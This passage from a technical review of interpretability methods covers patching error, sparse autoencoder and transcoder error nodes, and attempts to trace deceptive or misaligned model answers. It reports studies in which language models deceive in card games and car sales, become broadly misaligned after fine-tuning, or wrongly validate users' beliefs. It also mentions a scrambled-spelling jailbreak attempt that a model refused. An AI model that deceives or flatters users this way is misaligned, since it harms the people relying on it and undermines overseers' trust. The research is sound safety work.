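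The argument is stronger for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patched a head's output, so any curvature must come from later in the network. The correction reduced the median error on Pythia-410M from 4.1% to 1.1%. They report that the correction did better than AtP*, but they had to write their own version of AtP* for the comparison. As they describe it, their version blocks the gradient for components that move to a different part of their activation function, whereas the original blocks each layer in turn.

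### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang correct the error more directly with a method called Guided-AP. They patch a few components exactly, measure attribution patching's error on those components, and use it to correct the estimates for the components they did not patch.

This can work because the errors have a pattern. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error on test prompts, and their errors tended to be in the same direction on other prompts. Errors within a single prompt also often have the same sign. In about half of the cases tested in Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's neurons had errors with the same sign.

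For a single prompt, the method is limited to 256 exact patches in a layer of 14,336 neurons. It uses 64 on a random sample that covers neurons with small and large estimates equally. It then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. It uses the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The median matters because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04 and −0.90, the median is −0.03 but the mean is −0.20, and shifting by the mean would make most of the estimates less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead of from a random sample, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

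The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B on the name task. The error is the sum of the absolute errors in a layer divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates only | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
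| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches for all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, though the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. This is strong evidence against correcting components individually. Two of the three authors also wrote the paper that proposed the Hessian correction.

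Guided-AP reduced the error by 17% to 26% on Gemma's three tasks, and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same time for exact patches alone. The practical benefit is smaller than it may appear, because the error was already below 2% on all three Gemma tasks, and exact patching of the largest estimates already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP mainly improves the estimates of the many small effects.

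The method can also estimate each attention head's usual error from earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches on 50 prompts and used them to correct the estimate of each head's average effect over 100 new prompts. On factual statements, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, without any exact patches on the new prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. They attribute this to patching mainly heads with large estimates, whose errors may not have been typical. Where the correction helped, they project that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the correction used.

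### How close this comes to an error estimate

For a small enough patch, Zhang and Wang's curvature term has an effectivity index (the ratio of estimated to true error) close to 1. But the two prompts determine the patch's size, so researchers can't shrink it as an engineer would shrink the cells of a mesh. The nearest equivalent is to take more steps.

The bound on the cubic remainder is not a guarantee either, because nobody knows the smoothness constant L₃. Zhang and Wang estimated it from Hessian-vector products at the start, middle and end of each patch. Their estimate can't exceed the true value but may fall below it, since H may change faster between those points or in other directions. The bound computed from it held in 82% of cases on GPT-2 and 95% on Gemma-2-2B, while a real bound would always hold. Failures on GPT-2 were especially common in the first layer. The dual-weighted residual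 method often lacks a guaranteed bound too, so this alone would not rule out using the estimate. However, three Hessian-vector products take far more compute than the exact patch, which would make the bound unnecessary.

An exact patch takes little compute, which gives researchers an advantage over engineers, who cannot look up the true solution at a few random points. Kramár and colleagues use exact patches to check for missed components. They patch random groups of components together and compare the average effect of groups that include a given component with the average for groups that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at 99% confidence for example, on the largest effect the ranking could have missed. Of these methods, this comes closest to a usable error bound, but it assumes that effects within a group roughly add up.

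A small random sample of individual patches can measure the typical error well but miss the largest errors. If four components account for most of the error, a random sample of one component in ten would miss all four about two thirds of the time.

Interactions between heads remain the largest gap. Correcting each head's own effect does not measure them, and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form more than 500,000 pairs. The backup heads in the name task could therefore still have small scores after a perfect correction.

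All these methods also use the exact effect of a patch as the ground truth. In the earlier example with J = 3RP, an estimate with no error would give R an effect of 0 with one choice of second prompt and −3 with another, and neither number would show whether R's original value was wrong.

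## Measuring what a feature-based explanation leaves out

Even an exact patching score does not show what a component's value represents. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, and one suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers have therefore trained additional networks to rewrite a model's internal values as combinations of features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts such as Texas or acronyms.

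Rewriting a model's internal values in terms of features is never exact. The local error is the part of an internal value that the features fail to reproduce. The reference is now the original model, so this is an error in the explanation, whether or not the model's answer is right.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of values at one point in a model, such as the residual stream for one word. An encoder turns this list into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of values the same length as the original. A decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by its feature's direction and adds up the results.

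Training brings this sum as close as possible to the original list while keeping few features active. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so researchers label them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly. The full set of features is called a dictionary. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, for example, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 32,768 features for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 3,584 values per word at each layer, and allowed about 128 features to be active at once.

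If x is the original list, the autoencoder splits it into

x = (Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b) + ε

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction and b is a constant list. The part in brackets is the reconstruction, and ε is the error node. Because ε is defined as whatever the reconstruction misses, the equation always holds, and one can put the right-hand side into the model in place of x without changing any output.

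Each term is now a separate component. If g is the sensitivity of J to x, feature i contributes fᵢ(vᵢ · g) and the error node contributes ε · g.

### A small error in a sensitive direction

Suppose x is (3, 1) and J = 0.1x₁ + 4x₂, which gives 4.3. The sensitivity is (0.1, 4), so J depends much more on the second value. Two dictionaries reconstruct x differently:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
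|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | (2, 1) | (3, 0.8) |
| Error node | (1, 0) | (0, 0.2) |
| Error as a share of x (squared lengths) | 10% | 0.4% |
| Contribution of the error node to J | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Share of J | 2% | 19% |

B's error is a fifth as long as A's but contributes eight times as much. Training an autoencoder to minimise squared error would still favour B.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an alternative, the end-to-end autoencoder, which learns to minimise the change in the model's output probabilities instead of the squared error. This takes sensitivity into account during training, but only for the model's predictions in general, so the error could still be large for a particular J.

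### Error nodes in feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, included error nodes in the search for a circuit. They trained autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders' errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in these values. They scored every feature and error node by attribution patching with an averaged gradient.

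The main task was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to reproduce half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because one error node contains a list of values and a neuron has only one. Performance collapsed when they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, but fell less when they removed those for the MLP and attention outputs.

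The residual stream accumulates the outputs of earlier layers, which may be why its error nodes matter so much. If an autoencoder misses something at one layer, the next layer's autoencoder may miss it too. However, removing just a few of the circuit's features eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error node in place.

A published explanation also omits more than error nodes. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues limited the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label each one. When they set everything else to its average value, the circuit retained only 21% of the model's performance.

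Incomplete explanations can still be useful. In another test, gender perfectly predicted profession in a classifier's training data, so the classifier largely learned to detect gender. On balanced data, its answers matched people's professions 61.9% of the time and their genders 87.4% of the time. After a person removed the features that seemed irrelevant to profession, its answers matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54.0% of the time.

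### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the values at one point in a model, but not the calculation that produced them. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

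Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one they used for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

When the transcoder replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Errors also compound from layer to layer in this test.

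To explain a single answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for that prompt. They add an error node for each layer and token, and keep the attention weights and normalisation scale at their values from the original run. The local model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this match is not evidence that the features explain the answer. A transcoder with no active features would also match, because the error nodes would contain the whole output of every MLP block.

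The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, error nodes and possible outputs. The weight of the link from an error node to a later feature is the error vector times the sensitivity of that feature's input to that vector. Since the attention weights and normalisation are fixed, everything between the two nodes is linear, so the incoming links add up exactly to the feature's input. Each error node covers only what one MLP block adds to the residual stream, so the graph doesn't count an early omission again at every later layer.

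Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for building these graphs, also includes error nodes.

The local replacement model leaves no remainder only while its feature values are unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues changed feature values in both this model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), and the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph can therefore account for every value in the original run and still wrongly predict the effect of changing one.

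### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. Both scores use the absolute value of each link and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1.

- **Completeness** is the share of a node's input that comes from features or input tokens, averaged over all nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
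- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens through features alone.

Suppose an input token affects one feature, which affects another, which affects the output. At each of the three steps, 80% of the input comes from this chain and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because it counts only paths with no error nodes.

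Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for an example prompt:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The difference in replacement scores may come mostly from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If every step kept the same share, replacement would be 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for separate transcoders. Both are close to the reported scores.

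Shorter paths may leave out steps in the model's computation. On a prompt about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, the graph with separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. If these features do reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer graph is less accurate here despite its higher replacement score.

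The scores also depend on how much of the graph researchers keep, because removed nodes count as errors. In an example about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for the default graph with 55. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a stricter version from the website Neuronpedia, in which only features that the researcher has placed in labelled groups count towards the score. The same score can therefore mean different things in different papers.

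Neither score covers the reasons for the attention weights, because the graph treats those weights as fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" when asked which of 1776, 1945 and 1865 was the year the Second World War ended. Its graph traced the answer to features on the tokens after "(B)", but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. A graph with no error nodes could still omit this step.

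*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though it calls this hard to quantify. It adds that even the successful case studies capture only a small part of what the model does.

### The errors are not random

If reconstruction errors pointed in random directions, most would have little effect on J. In a model with 3,584 values per word, a random error typically contributes about a sixtieth (1/√3584) as much to J as an error of the same length in the direction to which J is most sensitive.

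*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an experiment that Wes Gurnee ran on GPT-2 small with about two million tokens of text. In one run he replaced an internal value with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, and in another with a random point at the same distance from the original. For the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the model's output probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The gap for the residual stream remained when he replaced the value of just one token, so it did not come only from errors accumulating across the text.

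The gap may exist because changes in a random direction do unusually little harm, rather than because autoencoders are especially bad at preserving what the model uses. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared in two follow-up studies, which instead moved each internal value along the difference between two real ones. A typical reconstruction error therefore seems to be about as harmful as a realistic change of the same size.

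Engels and colleagues also tested how well a linear formula could predict an autoencoder's error from the original internal values. They used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, fitting the formula to 150,000 internal values and testing it on about 97,000 others. In most layers, the formula predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. It predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself.

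If a dictionary is missing a feature for x₂, its error is (0, x₂) for every input, which is a linear function of x. If the dictionary has the feature but the feature is inactive whenever x₂ is below 1, the error in the second coordinate is x₂ when x₂ is below 1 and zero otherwise, and no linear function of x predicts it fully.

At a fixed number of active features, wider dictionaries had less of the linearly predictable error, as expected if they were learning missing features. But in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the rest of the error stayed about the same size. The published version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes that the sparse autoencoding process may introduce some of the error.

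The evidence that the two parts differ in kind is suggestive but not strong. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part. Its features also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Each part affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

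The most obvious remedy for a large error node is to train a wider dictionary for that layer, much as an engineer refines a mesh cell that contributes a large error. But if part of the error does not shrink with width, widening the dictionary will eventually stop helping. Choosing the active features with a slower, more careful search reduced the total error by 3% to 5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

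### Low error with the wrong features

Reducing the reconstruction error is probably not enough to make an explanation correct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when a model's activations all lie along one line, infinitely many dictionaries can reconstruct them perfectly with different features.

For example, suppose the value is (3, 0) and J = 0.1x₁ + 4x₂ as before, so J is 0.3. One dictionary uses a single feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 3. Another uses two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 2.5. Both reconstruct the value exactly, so both error nodes are zero. The single feature contributes 0.3 to J, while the two features contribute 8.15 and −7.85. Someone using the second dictionary would conclude that two strong influences nearly cancel, although x₂ is zero and the model may have no such influences.

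Experiments on real models show a similar problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions could move only slightly from random starting points. When the reconstructions replaced the original values, the nearly random versions preserved the model's predictions about as well as the ordinary ones, and sometimes better. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, with limited training, the reconstruction error could appear to have settled while features from separate training runs were hardly more alike than random ones.

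An autoencoder with a slightly larger error can also have better graph scores. Der and colleagues trained a nested autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B. Some of its features represent average values over a whole turn of a conversation, and others represent the details of individual words. Its error on individual words was 16.7%, compared with 16.2% for an ordinary autoencoder, but it had the highest completeness and replacement scores in a test on 300 conversations. The scores of all the autoencoders tested rose with the length of the conversation, and Der and colleagues leave the reason open. Comparisons are therefore safest between prompts of similar length.

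*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids reconstruction error by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. The neurons' values are exact, so the circuits need no error nodes. But the neurons still have to be interpreted, and people in Marks and colleagues' study rated neurons as significantly harder to interpret than features.

### Gaps in the explanation and mistakes by the model

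Each error node belongs to a particular layer and token, so a large contribution from one shows where the explanation of an output is incomplete and roughly by how much. It does not show what is missing. The node's values might represent one concept that the dictionary lacks, many small inaccuracies, or both.

A large error node also doesn't mean that the model made a mistake. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safeguards. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal-related features. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts.

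Conversely, a wrong answer can come from well-understood features. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", partly through features for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features and activated ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". Because the researchers produced this error by changing features, its cause is known to lie in them.

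Some features seem to respond to mistakes. Der and colleagues gave Qwen a chatbot's statement that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. In an autoencoder trained on averages over whole turns, one of the active features was labelled as incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. The researchers found no such feature among the 128 strongest from an ordinary autoencoder. This is weak evidence about mistakes in general, because they chose the example for its contrast and a language model wrote the labels. But it shows that whether a mistake is visible in an explanation can depend on which autoencoder is used.

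Error nodes might still help to detect mistakes statistically. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise faulty reasoning steps from their attribution graphs. The classifier's many inputs included the influence of the error nodes. Even if this influence were higher on average for faulty steps, unusual wording could also raise it, as in the request with scrambled spelling.

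To test a particular wrong answer more directly, a researcher could replace the error node's value with its value from a similar prompt that the model answers correctly. If the answer changes, the wrong answer depended on something in the error node, though the researcher would still have to find out what.

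## Tracing a deceptive or misaligned answer to its source

Deception is harder to trace than a wrong answer to a puzzle because nobody knows what a head or feature should have contained if the model had been honest. J is also less obvious to choose. Models don't compute honesty as a number, so researchers have to use one they can compute, such as the log-probability of a particular sentence. To replace the missing reference, recent studies have used an honest continuation of the same reasoning, another version of the same model, or good and bad answers to the same prompt.

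### An honest continuation of the same reasoning

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied four models that write out their reasoning before they act. They put the models in five settings where a model could gain by deceiving but was not instructed to. In a card game called Bluff, a player lays cards face down and announces their rank. In another, a car seller decides whether to disclose a defect. The program that runs each setting has a record of the true cards or defects, so it can label an action deceptive without a human judge.

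To find the sentence that decides the outcome, Merrill and Srivastava cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, let the model continue 50 times and count how many continuations end in a deceptive action. If 10 of the 50 do when the text stops after sentence 20, and 35 do when it stops after sentence 21, then sentence 21 has raised the deception rate from 20% to 70%. They call any sentence that raises the rate by more than 30 percentage points a deceptive commitment juncture. With 50 samples per estimate, 30 points is about three standard errors. Testing every sentence would take too long, so they use a binary search to find where the rate passes 50%, then eight further steps to narrow down the largest rise.

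They analysed 100,000 pieces of reasoning in this way, half of them deceptive. When people read an excerpt that stopped just before the juncture, a majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases. When the excerpt included the juncture, a majority did so in 78.7%. But many deceptive answers had no juncture. The share with one ranged from 58.2% for R1-Distill Qwen-7B to 16.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. In the rest, the deception rate may have risen gradually or been high from the start, and there is no single sentence to examine.

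At each juncture, the researchers take the deceptive sentence the model wrote and an honest sentence sampled from the same point. J is the average log-probability per token of the deceptive sentence. They score each attention head by attribution patching, with the honest sentence in place of a second prompt:

Σⱼ (zⱼᴴ − zⱼᴰ) · ∂J/∂zⱼᴰ

Here zⱼᴰ is the head's output at token j of the deceptive sentence, and zⱼᴴ is its output at token j of the honest one. A large negative score predicts that the honest activations would make the deceptive sentence less likely.

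They ranked the heads on examples from Bluff. They then patched groups of the top-ranked heads, doubling the group size each time, and kept the first group for which exact patching at least halved the probability per token. They tested the same heads on new Bluff examples and on the other settings. As a control, they patched in activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated examples. The table shows the percentage fall in the probability per token.

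| Model | Heads patched | Bluff, honest activations | Bluff, unrelated deceptive activations | Other settings, honest | Other settings, unrelated deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 57.6 | 32.5 | 52.8 | 18.7 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 53.2 | 34.3 | 48.2 | 20.6 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 45.5 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 75.4 | 67.1 | 77.3 | 69.1 |

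Honest activations at randomly chosen heads had much smaller effects, from about 3% to 29%, so the chosen heads matter for these sentences. Heads chosen on a card game also had similar effects in sales and negotiation. The evidence that these heads carry something specific to honesty is weaker. For Llama and GPT-OSS, unrelated deceptive activations produced most of the effect that honest ones did. Merrill and Srivastava point out that any foreign activation disrupts the probability of one exact sentence. The comparison also favored honest activations, because the researchers chose the heads by how well honest activations worked there.

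A useful further control would be a differently worded deceptive sentence from the same point in the reasoning. If its activations suppressed the first sentence as much as the honest ones did, the heads would be carrying information about the choice of wording or action rather than the difference between honesty and deception.

### Why the probability of one sentence can mislead

Suppose a model playing Bluff has three possible next sentences, two of which lead to deception. Patches A and B change the sentences' probabilities as follows.

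| | Before | After patch A | After patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll claim these are queens" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "I'll say I have two queens" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "I'll play my real queen" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability of deception | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Log-probability of the first sentence | −1.20 | −2.30 | −1.61 |

If J is the log-probability of the first sentence, patch A has a much larger effect on J than patch B, even though patch A only replaces one lie with another and patch B makes the model more honest.

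Merrill and Srivastava therefore also measured behaviour directly, though only in Qwen-7B. They steered the model by averaging the difference between honest and deceptive activations at the selected heads, then adding it to those heads while the model wrote the next 50 tokens. At ten points per setting where deception was likely, steering reduced the average deception rate from 63.0% to 51.9%. They consider this a lower bound on what stronger steering could do, because the model can return to deception once the steering stops. Still, the reduction is much smaller than the 57.6% fall in the probability per token.

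Even a perfect estimate of the deception rate depends on how the researchers define deception. In one setting, a guide directs someone through a maze and earns money for each instruction. Any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so a guide that misreads the map gets the same label as one that deliberately prolongs the route. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels describe actions, not intentions. If some of the labelled sentences are honest mistakes, the heads that suppress them may have more to do with planning than with deception.

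### The model before and after training

When a behaviour appears only after further training, the earlier version of the model can serve as the reference. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Their method is designed to separate the components that originate a behaviour from those that only pass it on. They did not study misalignment, but the same problem arises there.

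Suppose a neuron computes a = wx, a later head copies a, and J is the head's output. The input x is 1, and training raises w from 1 in the base model to 3 in the trained model. Activation patching runs both models on the same input and copies one component's output from the trained model into the base model. Weight patching copies the component's weights instead.

| Component | Effect of copying its activation | Effect of copying its weights |
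|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 2 | 2 |
| Head | 2 | 0 |

The neuron and the attention head look equally important when their activations are copied, because the head's output already includes the neuron's change. Copying their weights instead shows that training changed only the neuron.

A J based on the output text was hard to find, because an instruction such as "answer in capitals" affects the whole answer and not one token. Sun and colleagues ran the trained model with and without each instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one layer. J is the similarity between a model's internal values at that layer and this average difference, v. The score of a component c is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights restore:

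[J(base model with c's trained weights) − J(base model)] / [J(trained model) − J(base model)]

For a faster estimate, they replace the numerator with Σ Δθₚ · ∂J/∂θₚ, where Δθₚ is how much training changed weight p. Researchers use the same product, a known weight difference times a sensitivity, for quantised models.

The experiments covered three pairs of Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and six kinds of instruction, excluding others for which v was too weak to be reliable. In the 3-billion-parameter model, on the instruction to answer in capitals, activation patching mostly selected heads in the middle layers, and weight patching mostly selected neurons in early layers. Disabling the selected heads badly damaged performance, but copying them into the base model restored little of it. Copying in the early neurons restored much more. This fits the idea that the neurons originate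 the behaviour and the heads pass it on.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues traced backward from the 20 highest-ranked heads to find which neurons supplied them, and compared these with the neurons that weight patching had selected. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the overlap averaged 35% and was 54% for the best-matching head. The test doesn't seem fully independent, because the trace, like weight patching, multiplies weight changes by gradients of J. The trace restricts these gradients to paths through one head, but some overlap is still built in.

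Scoring every neuron exactly in the 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days, while the gradient estimate took 28 seconds. The two methods shared 80% of their top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model but only 49% in the largest, so the estimate could miss many important neurons there. To check the effect on behaviour, the researchers copied the top 5% of components into the base models. This recovered a substantial part of the instruction-following performance, and components chosen by weight patching did better than those chosen by activation patching.

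The same method could show which weight changes matter most in a model that has become misaligned through fine-tuning. A developer who still has the original model could go back to it, so finding those weights is mainly useful if the fine-tuning also taught the model something worth keeping. The method copies each head's weights except those for keys and values, which several heads may share, so it would miss a cause there.

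### Good and bad answers to one prompt

If a model misbehaves only some of the time, its bad answers can be compared with its own good answers to the same prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looking for sparse-autoencoder features that pushed the model towards the bad answers. They sampled 35 pairs of good and bad answers from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. They sampled another 148 pairs from a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

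J is the log-probability of a whole answer. Let a be the model's internal values at one token of the prompt, ā their average over many other prompts, and d the direction of a feature. The feature's estimated contribution to the answer is

(∂J/∂a · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

averaged over the tokens of the prompt. The score is its contribution to the bad answer minus its contribution to the good one. Suppose a feature measures 4 on this prompt and 1 on average. If each unit of it raises the log-probability of the bad answer by 0.2 and lowers that of the good answer by 0.1, it contributes 0.6 to one and −0.3 to the other, and its score is 0.9.

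This comparison partly solves the problem of the two lies about queens. If p is the probability of a bad answer, then for any internal value v that the prompt determines,

∂/∂v log(p/(1 − p)) = (average of ∂J/∂v over bad answers) − (average of ∂J/∂v over good answers)

The left-hand side is the sensitivity of the log-odds of misbehaviour. It is zero for a value that only shifts probability from one bad answer to another, because the value's effects on the bad answers cancel in the average. The equation holds when the model generates the answers and J is the sum of the log-probabilities of all their tokens. It also requires many samples, because the gradient for a single long answer mostly reflects its wording. Thirty-five pairs is a small sample, although averaging over prompts helps.

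Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 features with the highest attribution scores and steered with each one, either suppressing it in the misaligned model or activating it in an aligned model. GPT-5 graded the answers. They did the same with 100 features chosen by an earlier OpenAI method, which selects features whose activations differ most between the misaligned and aligned models. In both case studies, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

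This is good evidence that attribution finds influential features, but the methods compared differed in two ways: the older one used two models and no gradients, while the new one used paired answers and gradients. The steering test also mainly measures what a feature can do when someone turns it up or down. The researchers explain that a gradient alone is best for finding features that could cause an answer, while attribution is best for finding features that did cause it. One could test the second claim by setting a feature to its average value on the original prompts, sampling new answers and checking whether the bad ones became less common.

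The same feature ranked first in both case studies. It responded most to heated political writing, and turning it up made answers more provocative. Steering with it also had the strongest effect, with reported increases of 53% in misalignment and 40% in undesirable validation. A general tendency towards extreme language may therefore cause both problems. Turning up such a feature may also make almost any answer worse, whether or not the feature caused the original bad answers.

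### One component, three scores

The choice of reference can change a component's score even when J stays the same, just as the choice of second prompt can in the name task. Suppose a fine-tuned sales model has an internal value x that measures how much the prompt pushes for a sale, and J, the log-odds of hiding a defect, is wx. On this prompt x is 2, compared with an average of 0. Fine-tuning has raised w from 1 to 1.5, so J is 1.5 × 2 = 3.

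| Reference | What differs | Contribution to J |
|---|---|---|
| An honest continuation | Nothing, because both continuations share the prompt | 0 |
| The model before fine-tuning | w is 1.5 instead of 1 | 1 |
| The average prompt | x is 2 instead of 0 | 3 |

All three scores are correct. The pressure to sell doesn't explain why one continuation was honest and another deceptive. Fine-tuning accounts for a third of J, and the unusual prompt accounts for all of J.

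A similar difference arises when fine-tuning suppresses a helpful feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. It found that several were related to a helpful assistant persona and causally linked to aligned behaviour. Suppose such a feature's activation is 5 in the original model, 0 in the fine-tuned one and 0.1 on average over general text. Its local error is 5 with the original model as the reference but only 0.1 with the average, so a search using the average could easily miss it.

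The original model is a useful reference only if it behaved better. The models in Merrill and Srivastava's study deceived without being trained to, and may have no earlier, honest version. An honest continuation is available as long as the model doesn't deceive every time.

### Does locating a fault show where to repair it?

In the opening section's example, s = 3a + 0.1b. Suppose a is correct but b is 1 instead of 2, so s is too low by 0.1. The whole error comes from b, yet raising a by only about 0.033 would also correct s. An edit can therefore correct the output by changing a component that had no error, because the edit's effect depends on its size, while a component's contribution to the output error depends on how wrong that component was.

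In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For example, it completed "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain". They located each fact with causal tracing, which involves adding noise to the name so that the model no longer gives the answer, restoring the clean values around one layer, and measuring how much of the answer's probability returns. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of a single layer so that the model gave a false answer, such as "Sweden".

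The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. However, the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was no better at predicting whether an edit carried over to paraphrases or left related facts unchanged.

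Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing measures something different from what editing requires, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact while it computes an answer, but editing requires knowing where a change would best alter that answer. Layers add to the residual stream one after another, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. This seems the best explanation of the results, though the researchers note that it is still puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

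*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the relationship varies between models that produce text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing picked out were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. Three ways of locating the facts agreed closely in both models, so a poor localisation method does not explain the difference. These correlations compare whole layers, so tracing could pick out the best layers to edit without showing where to edit an individual fact, which is what the GPT-J study tested.

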